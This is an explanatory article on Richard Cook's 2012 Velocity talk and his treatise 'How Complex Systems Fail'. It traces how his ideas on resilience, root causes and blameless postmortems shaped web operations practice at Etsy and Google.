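# Richard Cook's 2012 Velocity talk and its influence on software operations

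## How a physician's essay on accidents reached web operations

Richard I. Cook (1953–2022) was an American anaesthesiologist who studied how accidents happen in hospitals and other hazardous workplaces. In June 2012 he spoke for about half an hour at Velocity, a conference in Santa Clara, California, for engineers who keep large websites running. He called the talk "How Complex Systems Fail", the title of a paper he had written in 1998 and revised in 2000, though the talk is not a reading of the paper. The paper, subtitled "Short Treatise on the Nature of Failure", lists eighteen propositions about accidents. Web engineers had been recommending it to each other since at least 2009. Software companies later drew on his ideas, and those of other safety researchers, when they changed how they review outages.

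### The people who keep websites up

Web operations is the work of keeping a large website or internet service running. O'Reilly (2010), the technology publisher that ran Velocity, described it as the expertise a start-up needs when traffic suddenly jumps, or when a new feature brings a mature application down. Engineers call such an event an incident, a word that covers both the unwanted behaviour and the urgent response to it. Incidents are routine. In a later talk, *Working at the Center of the Cyclone*, Cook (2018) put the rate at ordinary firms at one to five acknowledged incidents a day. After a serious incident, the team holds a postmortem, a meeting to work out what happened and what to change, which usually includes a written report.

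Traditionally, developers wrote code, and a separate operations staff deployed it and was held responsible when it broke. DevOps is a movement to have the two groups share responsibility for the running system. John Allspaw and Paul Hammond of the photo-sharing site Flickr helped start it with a 2009 Velocity talk that described deploying new code more than ten times a day. On the podcast *Resilience in Action*, Allspaw later called the idea a grassroots one and said that no rule had forbidden the people who write code to deploy it. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's name, now widely used, for running services with software engineers and explicit reliability targets. It overlaps heavily with DevOps. In *Foreword II* to one of Google's SRE books, an early DevOps participant guesses that the term DevOps might never have existed had Google published its methods sooner.

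In *Velocity Farewell*, Souders (2016) recalls giving a talk at Amazon after publishing his 2007 book on website speed. Someone asked him afterwards where people with such interests met, and he could not think of anywhere. Over dinner, O'Reilly's staff and a few engineers settled on a conference that would join website performance to operations, since both groups worked on optimisation. The first Velocity took place in June 2008. Souders chaired it with Jesse Robbins, who had been Amazon's "master of disaster", responsible for making its services withstand failures. Allspaw spoke that year and later became a co-chair. By its third year the conference drew more than 1,200 people, double the original number according to O'Reilly (2010), and the chairs had added a track on culture, which made room for talks about how people work.

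### Cook before 2012

Cook started out as a software engineer at Control Data Corporation, a computer maker, in the days of punch cards, according to *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook*, a memorial by his colleagues at Adaptive Capacity Labs. In 1980 he decided to go to medical school, partly because computers seemed likely to support clinical work one day. He qualified in 1986 and the next year joined the anaesthesiology department at Ohio State University as a researcher, studying how physicians performed and dealt with computers when something went wrong in the operating room.

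In 1988 Cook began working with David Woods, whose research group had just moved to Ohio State. Woods had come to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. On John Willis's podcast Profound, he recalled that engineers in Pittsburgh asked him to explain how people had gone wrong in the accident and how computers could help them do better, and that no book on the question existed. Cook dated modern safety research to the same event. In an interview with the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen (2012), weeks before the Velocity talk, he said the plant's design made it impossible for the operators to work out what was happening, and that nobody could have controlled it satisfactorily. Several of their actions made the accident worse, but he rejected the common reading that their mistakes caused the partial meltdown.

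In 1992, a computerised infusion device delivered a significant dose of medication while apparently switched off. The anaesthesia team reacted quickly enough that the drug went into a garbage can instead of the patient. Cook spent the next 48 hours building an apparatus, partly with skills from amateur radio, to reveal what the device was doing that its display didn't show. He and his partners found many design problems and extended the research to aviation, space operations and semiconductor manufacturing. In 2004, Cook joined the meeting in Sweden that launched resilience engineering, the study of how people and organisations adapt to surprise.

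Cook worked at the University of Chicago from 1994 until 2012. In April 2012 he took up Sweden's first chair in patient safety, at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He planned to keep giving anaesthetics one or two days a week, and told Läkartidningen that it would be idiotic to pronounce on Swedish health care without taking part in it.

### The eighteen propositions

The treatise runs to about four pages, though Cook originally fit it onto two pages of card stock for easy reference. It condenses a large body of safety research but cites very little of it. One of its two footnotes refers to a book on how the Huli people of New Guinea assign liability for accidents and to an unpublished sociology dissertation, and the other is a remark about hindsight. The lack of citations is the only complaint in *Richard Cook* (Overclock, 2014), a blog post by an engineer who had read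 the paper about three times. The complaint is fair, since Cook gives conclusions and readers have to find the evidence elsewhere.

An invented outage illustrates the propositions. Suppose an online shop keeps a standby copy of its customer database. The copying stopped three weeks ago, and nobody noticed because an engineer had muted the alarm after repeated false alerts. On Friday a developer releases a feature that adds one database query to every page, which is harmless at normal traffic. Then a marketing email doubles the traffic, and the main database becomes very slow. The engineer on call switches the site to the standby, so customers see their orders as they were three weeks ago.

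Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* starts from the claim that systems such as transport, health care and power generation are hazardous by nature (proposition 1). People respond to the hazards by building layers of defence over time, from backup equipment to training and work rules (2). These defences usually work, so a catastrophe requires several small faults to combine, each necessary but sufficient only together (3). A changing mixture of these faults is always present (4), so the system runs in "degraded mode", kept going by its redundancy and by the people who work around its flaws (5). Catastrophe is possible at any time (6).

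Cook derives his best-known proposition, that naming a "root cause" after an accident is "fundamentally wrong" (7), from the claim about combinations. If no contributor was sufficient by itself, he argues, singling one out reflects a social need to blame something specific. Engineers still argue over this. Hindsight makes the problem worse (8), because once people know the outcome, the warning signs look more obvious than they were. The engineer on call then seems careless for trusting the standby, although a standby is meant to be relied on at such a moment.

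If each fault was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the outage, so why not pick one and fix it? Cook answers in proposition 15 that the same accident is already very unlikely to happen again, because the mixture of faults keeps changing, while the usual remedies add complexity and create new places where faults can go unnoticed. If the shop responds by requiring two managers to approve every switch to the standby, it guards against a repeat of last Friday's outage but slows the response to the next one, which will probably involve something else. Cook offers no figures to support this. His argument is plausible for remedies that obstruct the operator, which are the ones he has in mind, but less so for repairs like restarting the copying.

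The largest group of propositions concerns the people who operate the system. They have to maintain output and protect against failure at the same time, but outsiders tend to see only the first role in quiet periods and only the second after an accident (9). All their actions are gambles, including the ones that succeed (10). If the standby had been up to date, the shop would have praised the engineer for a quick recovery after making the same decision. Organisations are often deliberately vague about how much risk they will accept for a given level of output, and the people who work directly on the system, at the "sharp end", decide through their actions (11).

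Operators also adapt the system from moment to moment, for example by moving resources to where they expect demand or preparing a way to retreat (12). Their expertise changes as technology changes and experts leave, so an organisation has to use its scarce experts on today's hard problems and still train their successors (13). Cook concludes that people create safety continuously, mostly through ordinary work that nobody remarks on (17). They need experience of failure to do this well (18), because that is the only way they learn where performance starts to deteriorate or becomes hard to predict.

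Change introduces new forms of failure (14). A technology that removes frequent small failures can make rare large ones possible, and because those are rare, several more changes may be made before one occurs, which makes its cause hard to trace. Automating the switch to the standby would spare the shop's engineers many small repairs at night, but it might one day move every customer to a bad copy before anyone had checked it. Safety belongs to the system as a whole and not to any device, person or department (16), so nobody can buy it separately. Cook told Läkartidningen that you cannot go to the supermarket and find a bottle of safety next to the crisps.

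### From a recommendation to a book chapter

Cook never mentions software in the treatise. Allspaw came across it through the engineer Benjamin Black, who had been recommending it as required reading, around the time Allspaw left Flickr for the online marketplace Etsy. He ran infrastructure and operations there and later became chief technology officer. He was already looking for something like it. He recalls on Resilience in Action that he could not explain how software engineers did their work so well when they could wreck things at almost every step.

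In November 2009, Allspaw wrote about Cook's treatise, *How Complex Systems Fail*, on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He urged web engineers to take thirty minutes to read it, though he acknowledged that Cook might never have thought of applying it to websites. He picked out propositions 7, 14, 16 and 18, and expected the one on root causes to be controversial. He agreed that a team that settles on a single underlying cause can fool itself into thinking the problem will never return, but he still saw value in "5 Whys", a technique in which a team asks "why?" about five times to trace a symptom to its origin. He later added a note to the post withdrawing that endorsement.

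Commenting on proposition 14, Allspaw warned his fellow operations engineers against their habit of using the dangers of change as a reason to refuse it. He wanted them to work with developers to make each change less risky. This reading is to be expected from a DevOps advocate, and Cook's text does not tell anyone to stop changing things. Proposition 18 was Allspaw's favourite, though he changed its meaning slightly. Cook writes about operators having an accurate sense of the hazards, while Allspaw writes about fear, which he thought engineers should embrace and use to guide their designs. He does not comment in the post on the propositions about gambles and the sharp end.

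Willis, who was active in DevOps early on, says on Profound that Allspaw's posting of the treatise "just shook everybody". He is an admirer recalling events from about fifteen years earlier, but his account fits with another recollection. The host who introduced Cook at a London conference in 2018 had first encountered him through the paper almost ten years before.

The book came out of Velocity too. At the 2009 conference, Mike Loukides of O'Reilly told Allspaw that the publisher wanted a volume on web operations, as Allspaw recounted on Kitchen Soap in May 2010. Allspaw and Robbins recruited the contributors, most of whom ran websites for a living, and planned to have the book in print for Velocity 2010. *Web Operations* (Allspaw and Robbins, 2010) reprinted the treatise as chapter 7, between a chapter on monitoring and one on managing online communities. In his introduction to it, Allspaw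 wrote that on first reading he had been convinced that Cook wrote the piece specifically for web operations. He said in 2011 that he had been "lucky to convince" Cook to allow the reprint, and in 2014 that he had insisted on it.

By April 2011 Allspaw had read well beyond the treatise. Kitchen Soap's *Resilience Engineering* introduced web engineers to Woods, Erik Hollnagel, Sidney Dekker and James Reason, who had studied accidents in aviation, medicine and industry. Allspaw conceded that web operations differed in an important way, because its accidents do not harm or kill people. He thought the findings still applied because the work involved people and machines under high stress.

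Here he took up points he had passed over in 2009. He wrote that safety develops because of "us messy humans" and not in spite of them, and that an investigation that arrives at "human error" has only reached its starting point and will get no further if people expect to lose their jobs for a mistake. He already preferred recovering quickly to failing rarely, and he found support for this in the field. Engineers measure the two as mean time to repair and mean time between failures. Cook later told an audience of technologists that mean time to repair is nonsense.

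### How Cook came to speak

Neither Allspaw nor Cook appears to have published an account of how Cook was invited to speak at Velocity in 2012. The circumstances suggest that Allspaw invited him. Allspaw helped organise the conference, had persuaded Cook to allow the reprint two years before, and, according to Woods, later invited Woods to speak there. The closest source to a first-hand account is Kitchen Soap's *Translations Between Domains* (2014), in which Allspaw describes Velocity as one of the ways he hoped to bring people "over the bridge" from safety science into software. He urges readers to watch Cook's 2012 and 2013 keynotes but does not describe how Cook came to give either one.

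The conference ran from 25 to 27 June 2012 at the Santa Clara Convention Center, and Patient Safety Learning's *Velocity 2012* dates the video of Cook's talk to the last day. Two days later, an outage at Amazon's cloud service took down Instagram and Netflix, among others. Microsoft's *thinking about complex systems and cloud availability*, a blog post from the following week, cited Cook's "famous paper" to help make sense of the outage. The talk, given only a week or so earlier, is unlikely to have made the paper famous.

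## What Cook told the Velocity audience

Cook gave one of the morning keynotes at Velocity 2012, probably on 26 June. The Agile Admin's *Velocity 2012 Day Two* (2012), an attending engineer's notes, implies that he spoke on the second day, though the video is dated a day later. The engineer skipped the talk, partly because they had already read the treatise, but the talk made a different argument. According to Vinson's *How Complex Systems (don't) Fail*, a January 2014 blog post, Cook introduced it as "How Complex Systems Don't Fail".

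### Why systems keep running

The fullest account of the talk is *Designing for Resiliency will be so 2013*, published around New Year 2013 on High Scalability, a website about the architecture of large internet services. Cook began with the claim that the normal world is not well behaved. People who run systems often feel they have barely escaped a crash, yet most days pass without one. He was more surprised that there are so few accidents than that there are so many, and he asked whether systems keep running because of their designs or in spite of them.

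Cook's main story was about a hospital that replaced all its pumps at once. They were probably infusion pumps, which feed drugs or fluids into a patient at a set rate. A year later, 20% of them failed at the same time. Their software required an upgrade after one year, and a pump that missed it would not accept new commands.

Each step is easy to defend. With a single model of pump, nurses have only one set of controls to learn. A compulsory upgrade keeps old and possibly faulty software from staying in use for years, and a year seems ample notice. But the hospital had started using all the pumps at the same time, so they all reached the deadline at once. With pumps of different ages, the same rule would have disabled a few at a time. High Scalability does not explain why the other 80% kept working. A calendar reminder might have prevented the failure, but only if somebody had known about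 the deadline. Websites fail in a similar way when the certificates that prove their identity to browsers were all issued on the same day and expire together.

Cook presented such surprises as ordinary. Equipment that nobody has tried for years doesn't work when someone needs it. People use systems in ways the designers never expected, such as emailing very large files. Demand varies, and both the staff and the technology keep changing. Operators also have to settle conflicts between goals. Some are shallow, like whether to get a little more output, and others are deep, like whether to take a system down for repair or fix it while it runs.

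### The system as imagined and the system as found

The system as imagined is static and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same result. It is the system shown in diagrams, typically state transition diagrams, which show each condition the system can be in and what moves it from one to another. These diagrams rarely include the people who sit at screens and make the system run.

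The system as found changes constantly, and someone is always doing maintenance on part of it. Its behaviour is predictable only statistically, so an engineer can estimate how many pages will load slowly today but not which ones. Cook thought it was very hard to draw the system as found. One option he gave was the functional resonance analysis method, which maps how variations in everyday activities affect each other.

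Designers and developers work mostly with the system as imagined, while operators and repairers work with the system as found. Cook placed reviews of failures on the imagined side, with design. In the earlier example of the online shop, the diagram has an arrow from the main database to the standby copy. A reviewer who starts from the diagram will see the stopped copying as a departure from how the shop works, even though by the night of the outage the shop had been running without copying for three weeks.

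### Reliability and resilience

Cook used "resilience" to mean the combination of four activities that people carry out in the system as found. Monitoring means watching what the system is doing. Responding requires operators to work out where the system is heading before they intervene. Adapting means changing how the system works so that it behaves better. Cook considered learning the key component, and it takes place among operators and shift staff whom designers never meet. At the shop, the engineer on call might notice the slow database, realise that traffic will grow as more customers open the email, turn off the feature that adds the extra query, and warn the next shift about the muted alarm.

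Cook argued that designers build for reliability. They use stiff boundaries between parts, layers, redundancy, defence in depth, protection against interference, and procedures for assurance and accountability. But people want a running system to withstand brief disturbances, recover quickly and smoothly, give up lesser goals to protect greater ones, and cope with situations that nobody considered at design time. It also has to adapt, because operators must keep a design going for another three to five years when the thinking behind it is already four to seven years old and its successor is already becoming obsolete. Bryan Pendleton, an engineer who blogged about Cook's talk on 3 January 2013, gives nearly identical lists.

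A hospital case shows what giving up lesser goals involves. *Minding the Gaps*, a 2008 chapter that Cook wrote with Nemeth, Wears and others, describes an emergency department that started its evening shift at 15:00 with 43 admitted patients waiting for beds elsewhere in the hospital. Six critically ill patients arrived over the following hours. The department ran out of stretchers and sat new arrivals in chairs near the nursing station. Eventually the staff treated only life-threatening illness, and they lost track of who was in the unit and why. They regained control at about 22:00 with no known harm to any patient. The staff themselves decided to stop treating everyone else, and they had to judge when normal service was no longer possible.

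The two lists overlap more than Cook's contrast suggests. Redundancy, for example, also helps people adapt, because an engineer can take a faulty server out of use only if another server can do its work. Cook's complaint applies best to protections that restrict operators. A barrier that stops engineers from deleting a database by mistake may also stop them from repairing it.

### What Cook asked of designers

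Cook asked whether engineers could bring the two versions together in a system "as engineered", with resilience designed in ahead of time. He began with maintenance. Someone is always maintaining software, hardware, buildings and staff skills, so he wanted designers to plan for this from the start. On a website designed this way, engineers can update the servers one by one while customers keep shopping, instead of shutting the site down every Sunday night.

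He also wanted designers to show operators the controls and trust operators to use them. At three in the morning, the only people who can fix a problem are the ones at the screens. High Scalability calls this request subversive, because designers usually protect a system by making dangerous actions impossible. In software, the control might be a switch that turns off product recommendations without a new release. Such switches have risks too. At the same conference, Jay Parikh of Facebook described Gatekeeper, the company's tool for turning features on and off. According to The Agile Admin, a bug in Gatekeeper had once forced Facebook to shut down the site.

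Cook borrowed the idea of "lift points" from heavy machinery. Manufacturers know somebody will have to move a machine, so they mark where a crane can safely pick it up. He thought engineers were bad at providing lift points in code and in organisations. An online shop has a lift point if all its payments pass through one documented interface, because the owners can then replace the payment company without searching the whole program for references to it.

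Mental simulation means working out what an action will do before you take it. To do this, operators need to know how the system is configured and what state it is in, and Cook held designers responsible for showing them. If the control for switching to the standby database had shown how old that database's data was, the shop's engineer could have foreseen that customers would see old orders.

Cook's last major request was to open the black boxes, components whose inner workings are hidden from their users. Programmers deliberately hide detail so that they can use a component without studying it. Cook said that this practice, called abstraction, had "pretty much run its course". catwell (2012) transcribed this passage on 2 July 2012 in *Richard Cook (on resilience of complex systems)*. Cook called sealed devices "a deep mistake" because nobody can reason about how a system is actually working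 without knowing what is inside. High Scalability's notes match the transcription almost phrase for phrase here, which is some reason to trust them elsewhere.

Netflix shows both the danger of black boxes and their appeal. It relied on Amazon's service for spreading traffic across servers, had no backup, and suffered a long outage on Christmas Eve 2012. Its cloud architect, Adrian Cockcroft, said the company had looked into building its own service but tried to avoid work that would not set it apart. Opening or replacing a black box takes engineering time, so a company may reasonably prefer to accept an occasional outage.

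### The objection that nobody can understand so much

High Scalability admired the talk but concluded that Cook was asking for something developers cannot deliver. It argued that people build complex systems incrementally, so they only understand them incrementally. On this view, a large part of any system will always stay hidden, like the unconscious part of the mind, and nobody can expose it as fully as Cook wants.

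In the transcribed passage, Cook does not ask operators to understand everything. If he did, the objection would succeed, and his own description of the system as found would support it. An engineer who can look inside one misbehaving component does not need to understand the thousand others. Michael Nygard, who spoke at the same conference on patterns of software failure, told engineers to diagnose an error a couple of levels below the one where it appears. To do this, they need access to the lower levels when something breaks, but they don't need to understand the whole system beforehand.

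The objection applies more strongly to mental simulation, because predicting what an action will do may require an engineer to know about parts of the system that nobody on the team has examined. Programmers also need to hide detail to build large systems, and the published accounts of the talk give no rule for deciding which details should stay hidden. High Scalability itself saw DevOps as a partial answer. When the same people build and run a service, they can use what they learn from the system as found to change the code.

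### The New York talk and the drift towards accidents

Cook returned to Velocity in October 2013, in New York, with a talk called "Resilience in Complex Adaptive Systems: Operating at the Edge of Failure". The video runs 19 minutes. People often confuse this talk with the one from 2012, and even Allspaw later dated it to 2012. Cook remarked in both talks on how few accidents there are. But the best-known version of the remark, that the amazing thing about your system is "that it's up at all", comes from Miller (2013), a report in *The Experience* on the New York talk. The pump story and the requests to designers are from the 2012 talk.

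In New York, Cook used a model from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to explain why systems so often run close to failure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures an organisation's way of working as a point that moves inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails economically, its staff have more work than they can do, or there is an accident. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the point away from economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures drive it towards the accident boundary. People also make many small adjustments to local conditions, so the point jitters as it drifts, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules.

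Only an accident reveals exactly where the third boundary lies, so organisations set themselves a limit inside it, and the gap is their safety margin. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the model to hospitals and described how this limit moves. People step over it, nothing bad happens, and the exception becomes normal practice. After a painful, well-publicised accident, organisations move the limit back in, but it creeps outwards again over a long quiet period. Suppose the online shop has a rule that its main database should never exceed 60% of capacity. To save money, the managers choose a smaller machine, and the busiest hour reaches 65%. Nothing breaks, so they raise the limit to 70%, and by the time the marketing email goes out, the database has little capacity left to absorb the extra traffic.

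The model also explains how the protections from Cook's reliability list can decay. Rasmussen argued that when a system has several layers of defence, the failure of one has no visible effect, so people under pressure to cut costs let the layers weaken without noticing. The shop could run for three weeks with a useless standby because the main database was still working.

An organisation can also lurch towards the boundary instead of drifting. Cook and Rasmussen describe a surgical patient who could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One recovery patient was waiting for a bed in intensive care, where a patient was waiting for a bed on the ordinary ward. A man on that ward was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him. With no spare beds, a relative's late arrival could delay surgery. Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", nuclear engineers'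 slang for a boiler that has filled with water and suddenly becomes hard to control.

Cook told the New York audience that every system always operates at its capacity, because people use up each improvement by stretching the system further. Miller attributes the statement to Cook, but Cook and Rasmussen had already credited it to Hirschhorn as the "law of stretched systems".

For evidence of the drift, Rasmussen relied on investigations of disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in several departments had each been trying to save money or time. But investigators rarely study organisations that drifted for years without an accident, or that noticed the drift and pulled back. The model cannot show how close a company is to the boundary, and Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged that there were few research results on mapping an organisation's position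 over time. It is more useful for questioning a cost saving than for predicting an accident.

Rasmussen doubted that wider margins would help much, since people tend to use them up. He preferred to make the boundaries visible and let people practise near them. Miller saw something similar in Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a tool that introduces random failures to test whether the service can survive them. In *The Operations Gradient*, a June 2014 post, Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker questioned part of the case against margins. Rasmussen had cited evidence that drivers take more risks when conditions feel safer, but Brooker pointed out that road safety had improved greatly since then and that ski helmets do not seem to make skiers more reckless. He proposed giving operators a regular say in how close to the limit a system should run, so that their warnings would counter the pressures of cost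 and effort every day, not just after an accident.

### Early reactions

Attendees quoted Cook's talk on Twitter as they listened. Allspaw posted the line about the normal world, and another attendee posted Cook's four activities in order. High Scalability's *Stuff The Internet Says On Scalability For June 29, 2012* (2012) collected these posts within days, called the talk "the Alpha and Omega on resilience" and listed it as "Must See TV". It also reported that Allspaw and Souders had named resilience and automation as two of the conference's big ideas. Allspaw argued there that engineers should accept failure as a baseline and be able to inspect every part of a system, so the conference's organisers already agreed with much of what Cook said.

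Praise continued through the winter. High Scalability's *Resiliency is the New Normal*, a longer version of its notes, compared Cook with three other speakers on resilience, including Nassim Taleb, and called Cook's talk "by far the most practical". Pendleton recommended it to any serious systems engineer but was thankful that his own software was nowhere near safety-critical. But in New York, Cook told engineers that all their systems would become safety-critical, although they did not realise it yet. O'Reilly, promoting its own conference, described Cook's talk of the previous year as "highly appreciated" when it advertised Bergström's *The Best of Velocity* (2013), a webcast on risk held on 4 October.

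The New York talk seems to have been harder to follow. Fishman, in *The Next Frontiers*, wrote that Cook kept the crowd "befuddled and slack-jawed" and took off "at near light speed" after a few examples. Fishman lists the four activities as monitoring, alerting, anticipating and learning, so either Cook had revised his list or he went through it too quickly for Fishman to record it accurately. Miller, reporting on 21 October, counted the talk among the conference's highlights. O'Reilly's *Embracing Risk & Failure* (2014), a video collection released the following June, places it directly after the introduction.

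## Blameless postmortems and the dispute over root causes

Allspaw described Etsy's blameless postmortems on the company's engineering blog on 22 May 2012. In these, people can describe their actions in detail without fear of punishment. *Blameless PostMortems* (Franks, 2016) records the post's original web address, which contains the date. Cook spoke at Velocity about five weeks later, so the talk cannot have prompted the post, but an earlier book he wrote with other safety researchers did contribute to it.

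### What Etsy asked its engineers

Business Insider had praised Etsy's handling of mistakes the week before, and Allspaw wanted to explain how it worked. He later reposted the text on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. After an outage, Etsy asked the engineers involved to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they had expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Computer logs can supply the actions and times, but the company learns what the engineers expected and assumed only if they choose to talk.

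Allspaw argued that when managers punish someone for an outage, engineers trust them less and withhold details to protect themselves. The managers then know less about how people really do the work, and the engineers hear less about latent faults in the system. Those faults stay in place, more errors follow, and the managers punish somebody else. Allspaw gave no data for this cycle. He answered managers who think fear makes people careful by arguing that the engineer did what made sense at the time, and would otherwise have done something else. Fear can make people double-check their work, but it cannot prevent a mistake that nobody recognises at the time.

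Most of these ideas came from safety research. Allspaw took the name "Bad Apple Theory" from Sidney Dekker, who used it for the belief that a company can get rid of error by getting rid of careless people. He took the distinction between first and second stories from *Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Dekker, Cook, Leila Johannesen and Nadine Sarter. In a first story, human error causes the failure, and telling people to be more careful will solve the problem. In a second story, the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation, so reviewers have to find out why the action made sense. In the earlier example of the online shop, the first story is that the engineer on call switched to the standby database without checking it. The second story includes the false alerts that led a colleague to mute the alarm, and a switch that did not show how old the data was.

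Allspaw also quoted Erik Hollnagel, who holds that accidents happen because people think the bad outcome is impossible, unconnected to what they are doing, or worth risking, not because they gamble and lose. Cook, however, wrote in the treatise that everything an operator does is a gamble. The two views are mostly compatible if Cook means that outcomes are never certain and Hollnagel means that people seldom feel they are taking a chance.

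Allspaw said that engineers at Etsy were not "off the hook". They knew most about their own mistakes, so the company expected them to help design the fixes and teach their colleagues. He still distinguished acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, but he wanted the people at the sharp end to say where the boundary was.

### The eight that looked like a zero

Many readers accepted the argument and asked how to put it into practice. Etsy (2016) responded with a guide for the facilitators who lead review meetings, and announced it with a story adapted from real meeting notes. In the story, an engineer called Phil had caused a nine-minute outage. He apologised at the meeting and said he just hadn't been paying attention. His colleagues were relieved and ready to write "engineer error" in the report.

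The facilitator asked Phil to go back to the moment before he deployed the change, and put the code on the screen. Two colleagues had reviewed it and told him it looked good. Phil had then submitted it, waited for the automatic tests to finish and looked at the results page. When he opened that page in the meeting, a colleague read out that eight tests had failed. Phil insisted the number was zero, until he enlarged the text. The facilitator asked who else had seen a zero at first, and most people raised their hands. The page used a small italic font with slashed zeros, which made zeros and eights look alike.

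Telling Phil to pay attention would have achieved nothing, because he had checked the page. But a team that blamed only the font would be replacing one root cause with another. Etsy's tools also let an engineer deploy a change that had failed eight tests, and nobody in the story asks why.

Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016) set out the method in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* and thanked Cook for his comments on their drafts. The facilitator should have had no part in the incident and should talk beforehand to the people others would usually blame. In an hour-long meeting, the group spends 35 to 40 minutes going through the timeline. The facilitator asks "how" and avoids "why", because "why" tends to make people defend themselves or simplify the events into a chain of causes. If someone recalls that a system seemed a little off, the facilitator asks exactly what they saw.

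Allspaw and colleagues consider a meeting successful if at least one person learned something that will affect their work and at least half of those present would attend another. This is a low bar, because a team could meet it every month while its outages got worse.

### Google's version

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on SRE, tells the company's engineers to assume that their colleagues meant well during an incident and acted correctly on what they knew at the time. But it also requires them to write down the "root cause(s)" and the actions that would prevent a recurrence. Senior engineers review each draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep".

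The bibliography of Google's book lists both Cook's treatise and Allspaw's 2012 post. The postmortem chapter cites the post but not the treatise, and it refers readers to a beginner's introduction to root cause analysis for techniques. Google therefore agreed with Allspaw about punishment but did not take up Cook's objection to root causes.

Google's root causes are less simple than the term suggests. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) includes a sample postmortem for an invented 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service. The entry under "Root Causes" is a combination of exceptionally high load and a resource leak, a fault that makes a program gradually use up memory or another resource it needs.

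### Is there a root cause?

Three months before the Etsy post, Allspaw had argued in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, published on Kitchen Soap, that failures in complex systems have no root cause. He credited Cook with the central argument, that the contributors to an outage are each necessary but sufficient only together.

The *Postmortem Culture* chapter of Google's 2018 SRE workbook describes a real outage that is a good test case for the dispute over root causes. Engineers wanted to retire one rack of machines. The program they used listed the rack's active machines and erased their disks, but it failed at a later step, so the engineers ran it again. This time the list was empty because the machines were no longer active. A bug made the program treat an empty list as a list of every machine. Within minutes it erased the disks of all machines of that type worldwide, because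 its speed limits were too loose to stop it. Few users noticed, since Google's main data centres took over, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

The outage required the failed first run, the second run and the bug, and it would have stayed small if the limits had not been so loose. None of these four factors was enough alone, and the bug did no harm until somebody ran the program twice. There is no logical basis for ranking them, so it follows, as Cook concluded, that people choose a root cause rather than discover it.

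Engineers may have good reasons for calling a bug the root cause. They may only mean that it is the contributor most worth fixing. Programs will often fail halfway and engineers will always rerun them, but somebody can remove the bug, which will otherwise still be there next time. Similarly, a fire needs both oxygen and a match, but an investigator who gave them equal weight would not be much help.

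Readers of Allspaw's post raised similar objections. One insisted that the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 had a root cause, because the pilots held the nose up in a stall when they had enough height to recover by diving. Allspaw replied that they climbed for a reason, which investigators need to know to prevent similar accidents. Bill Wilson, who had worked in the nuclear industry, gave an example that was harder to answer. He had traced a software problem to a supplier whose testers concentrated on catching unintended changes and neglected to check that the intended ones worked. The same weakness had caused trouble several times in the previous two years or so. A contributor that recurs across failures deserves special attention even if it is never enough to cause one by itself. Wilson added that his training in about 1994 had taught him to expect two or three root causes, so Allspaw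 was partly attacking a view that some professionals had already given up.

Cook's argument is stronger as a warning that people tend to stop looking once they have named a root cause. If Google had fixed only the bug, the loose limits would have let the next bug do as much damage. Google also planned other repairs, including one to stop any single operation from affecting servers in different groups. Three years later a similar incident took some of the machines out of service, and Google reports that the earlier repairs greatly reduced its extent. This is one company's account of one case, without figures, but it is hard to reconcile with Cook's view that the same accident is very unlikely to happen again and that the usual remedies mostly add complexity.

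### Learning or repairs

Allspaw and colleagues write that the goal of a debriefing is to learn and "not to produce recommendations or remediation items", whereas Google says that "a postmortem with no action items is ineffective".

The case for putting learning first is that people propose repairs before they understand what happened. At Etsy, the facilitator asks them to write their ideas down, and many turn out to be irrelevant by the time the group has finished the timeline. A few participants then think about the rest for about two working days, a period the guide calls "soak time". The guide also describes a "dashboard trap", in which teams add another graph after every outage until engineers can no longer tell which graphs matter. Allspaw and his co-authors warn, as Cook does, that a hasty repair can make new kinds of accident more likely.

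But people forget what they learned, or leave, while a good repair keeps working whoever is on call. Google trusts changes to systems more than attempts to change people, and the workbook quotes the engineer Dan Milstein: "Let's plan for a future where we're all as stupid as we are today." Google also wants each repair to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state, because engineers often forget repairs that nobody tracks.

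Etsy and Google differ less in practice than in their slogans. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* lists recommendations among the results of a postmortem, and in 2015 the company told prospective investors that postmortems drove a significant share of its development work. Google's engineers hold reading clubs for old postmortems and re-enact past outages to train new staff. The difference matters most when the people in a meeting find nothing worth changing. Etsy's facilitator can end the meeting without proposing a change, but a Google team that follows the workbook has to propose one. Google also gives small prizes to the engineers who close the most action items, which may encourage trivial ones. The dispute hardly arises for a plain defect like the font, since Etsy's testing team wanted to fix it immediately.

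### Blameless or blame-aware

A rule against blame can stop people from talking. In The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, an engineer describes teams that shut down discussion of a colleague's mistake because "this is a blameless culture", and never found out why the colleague made it. Other teams recorded "human error" as the root cause and promised to take more care. The engineer also thinks that a person who keeps causing incidents is probably the problem, a view close to the Bad Apple Theory.

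J. Paul Reed, a consultant on software releases, has argued that no review can be blameless, because people blame by instinct. He prefers "blame-aware" reviews, in which participants admit the urge to blame and biases such as hindsight, then move past them. Nora Jones, founder of the incident-analysis company Jeli, uses the same term. She wants people to be able to name who did what, which they often avoid in meetings that are supposed to be blameless.

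"Blameless" is easiest to defend as a promise about what managers will do. A company can decide not to discipline people for what they report, and staff can see whether it keeps that promise. It cannot control what colleagues think of each other. Allspaw accepted in 2012 that hindsight bias would continue to cloud people's judgement, and that the tendency to explain events by someone's character was hard to escape. In the 2016 guide, he and his co-authors warned that even subtle social punishment silences people. Reed and Jones are therefore correcting the name, and how some teams apply it, more than the original idea.

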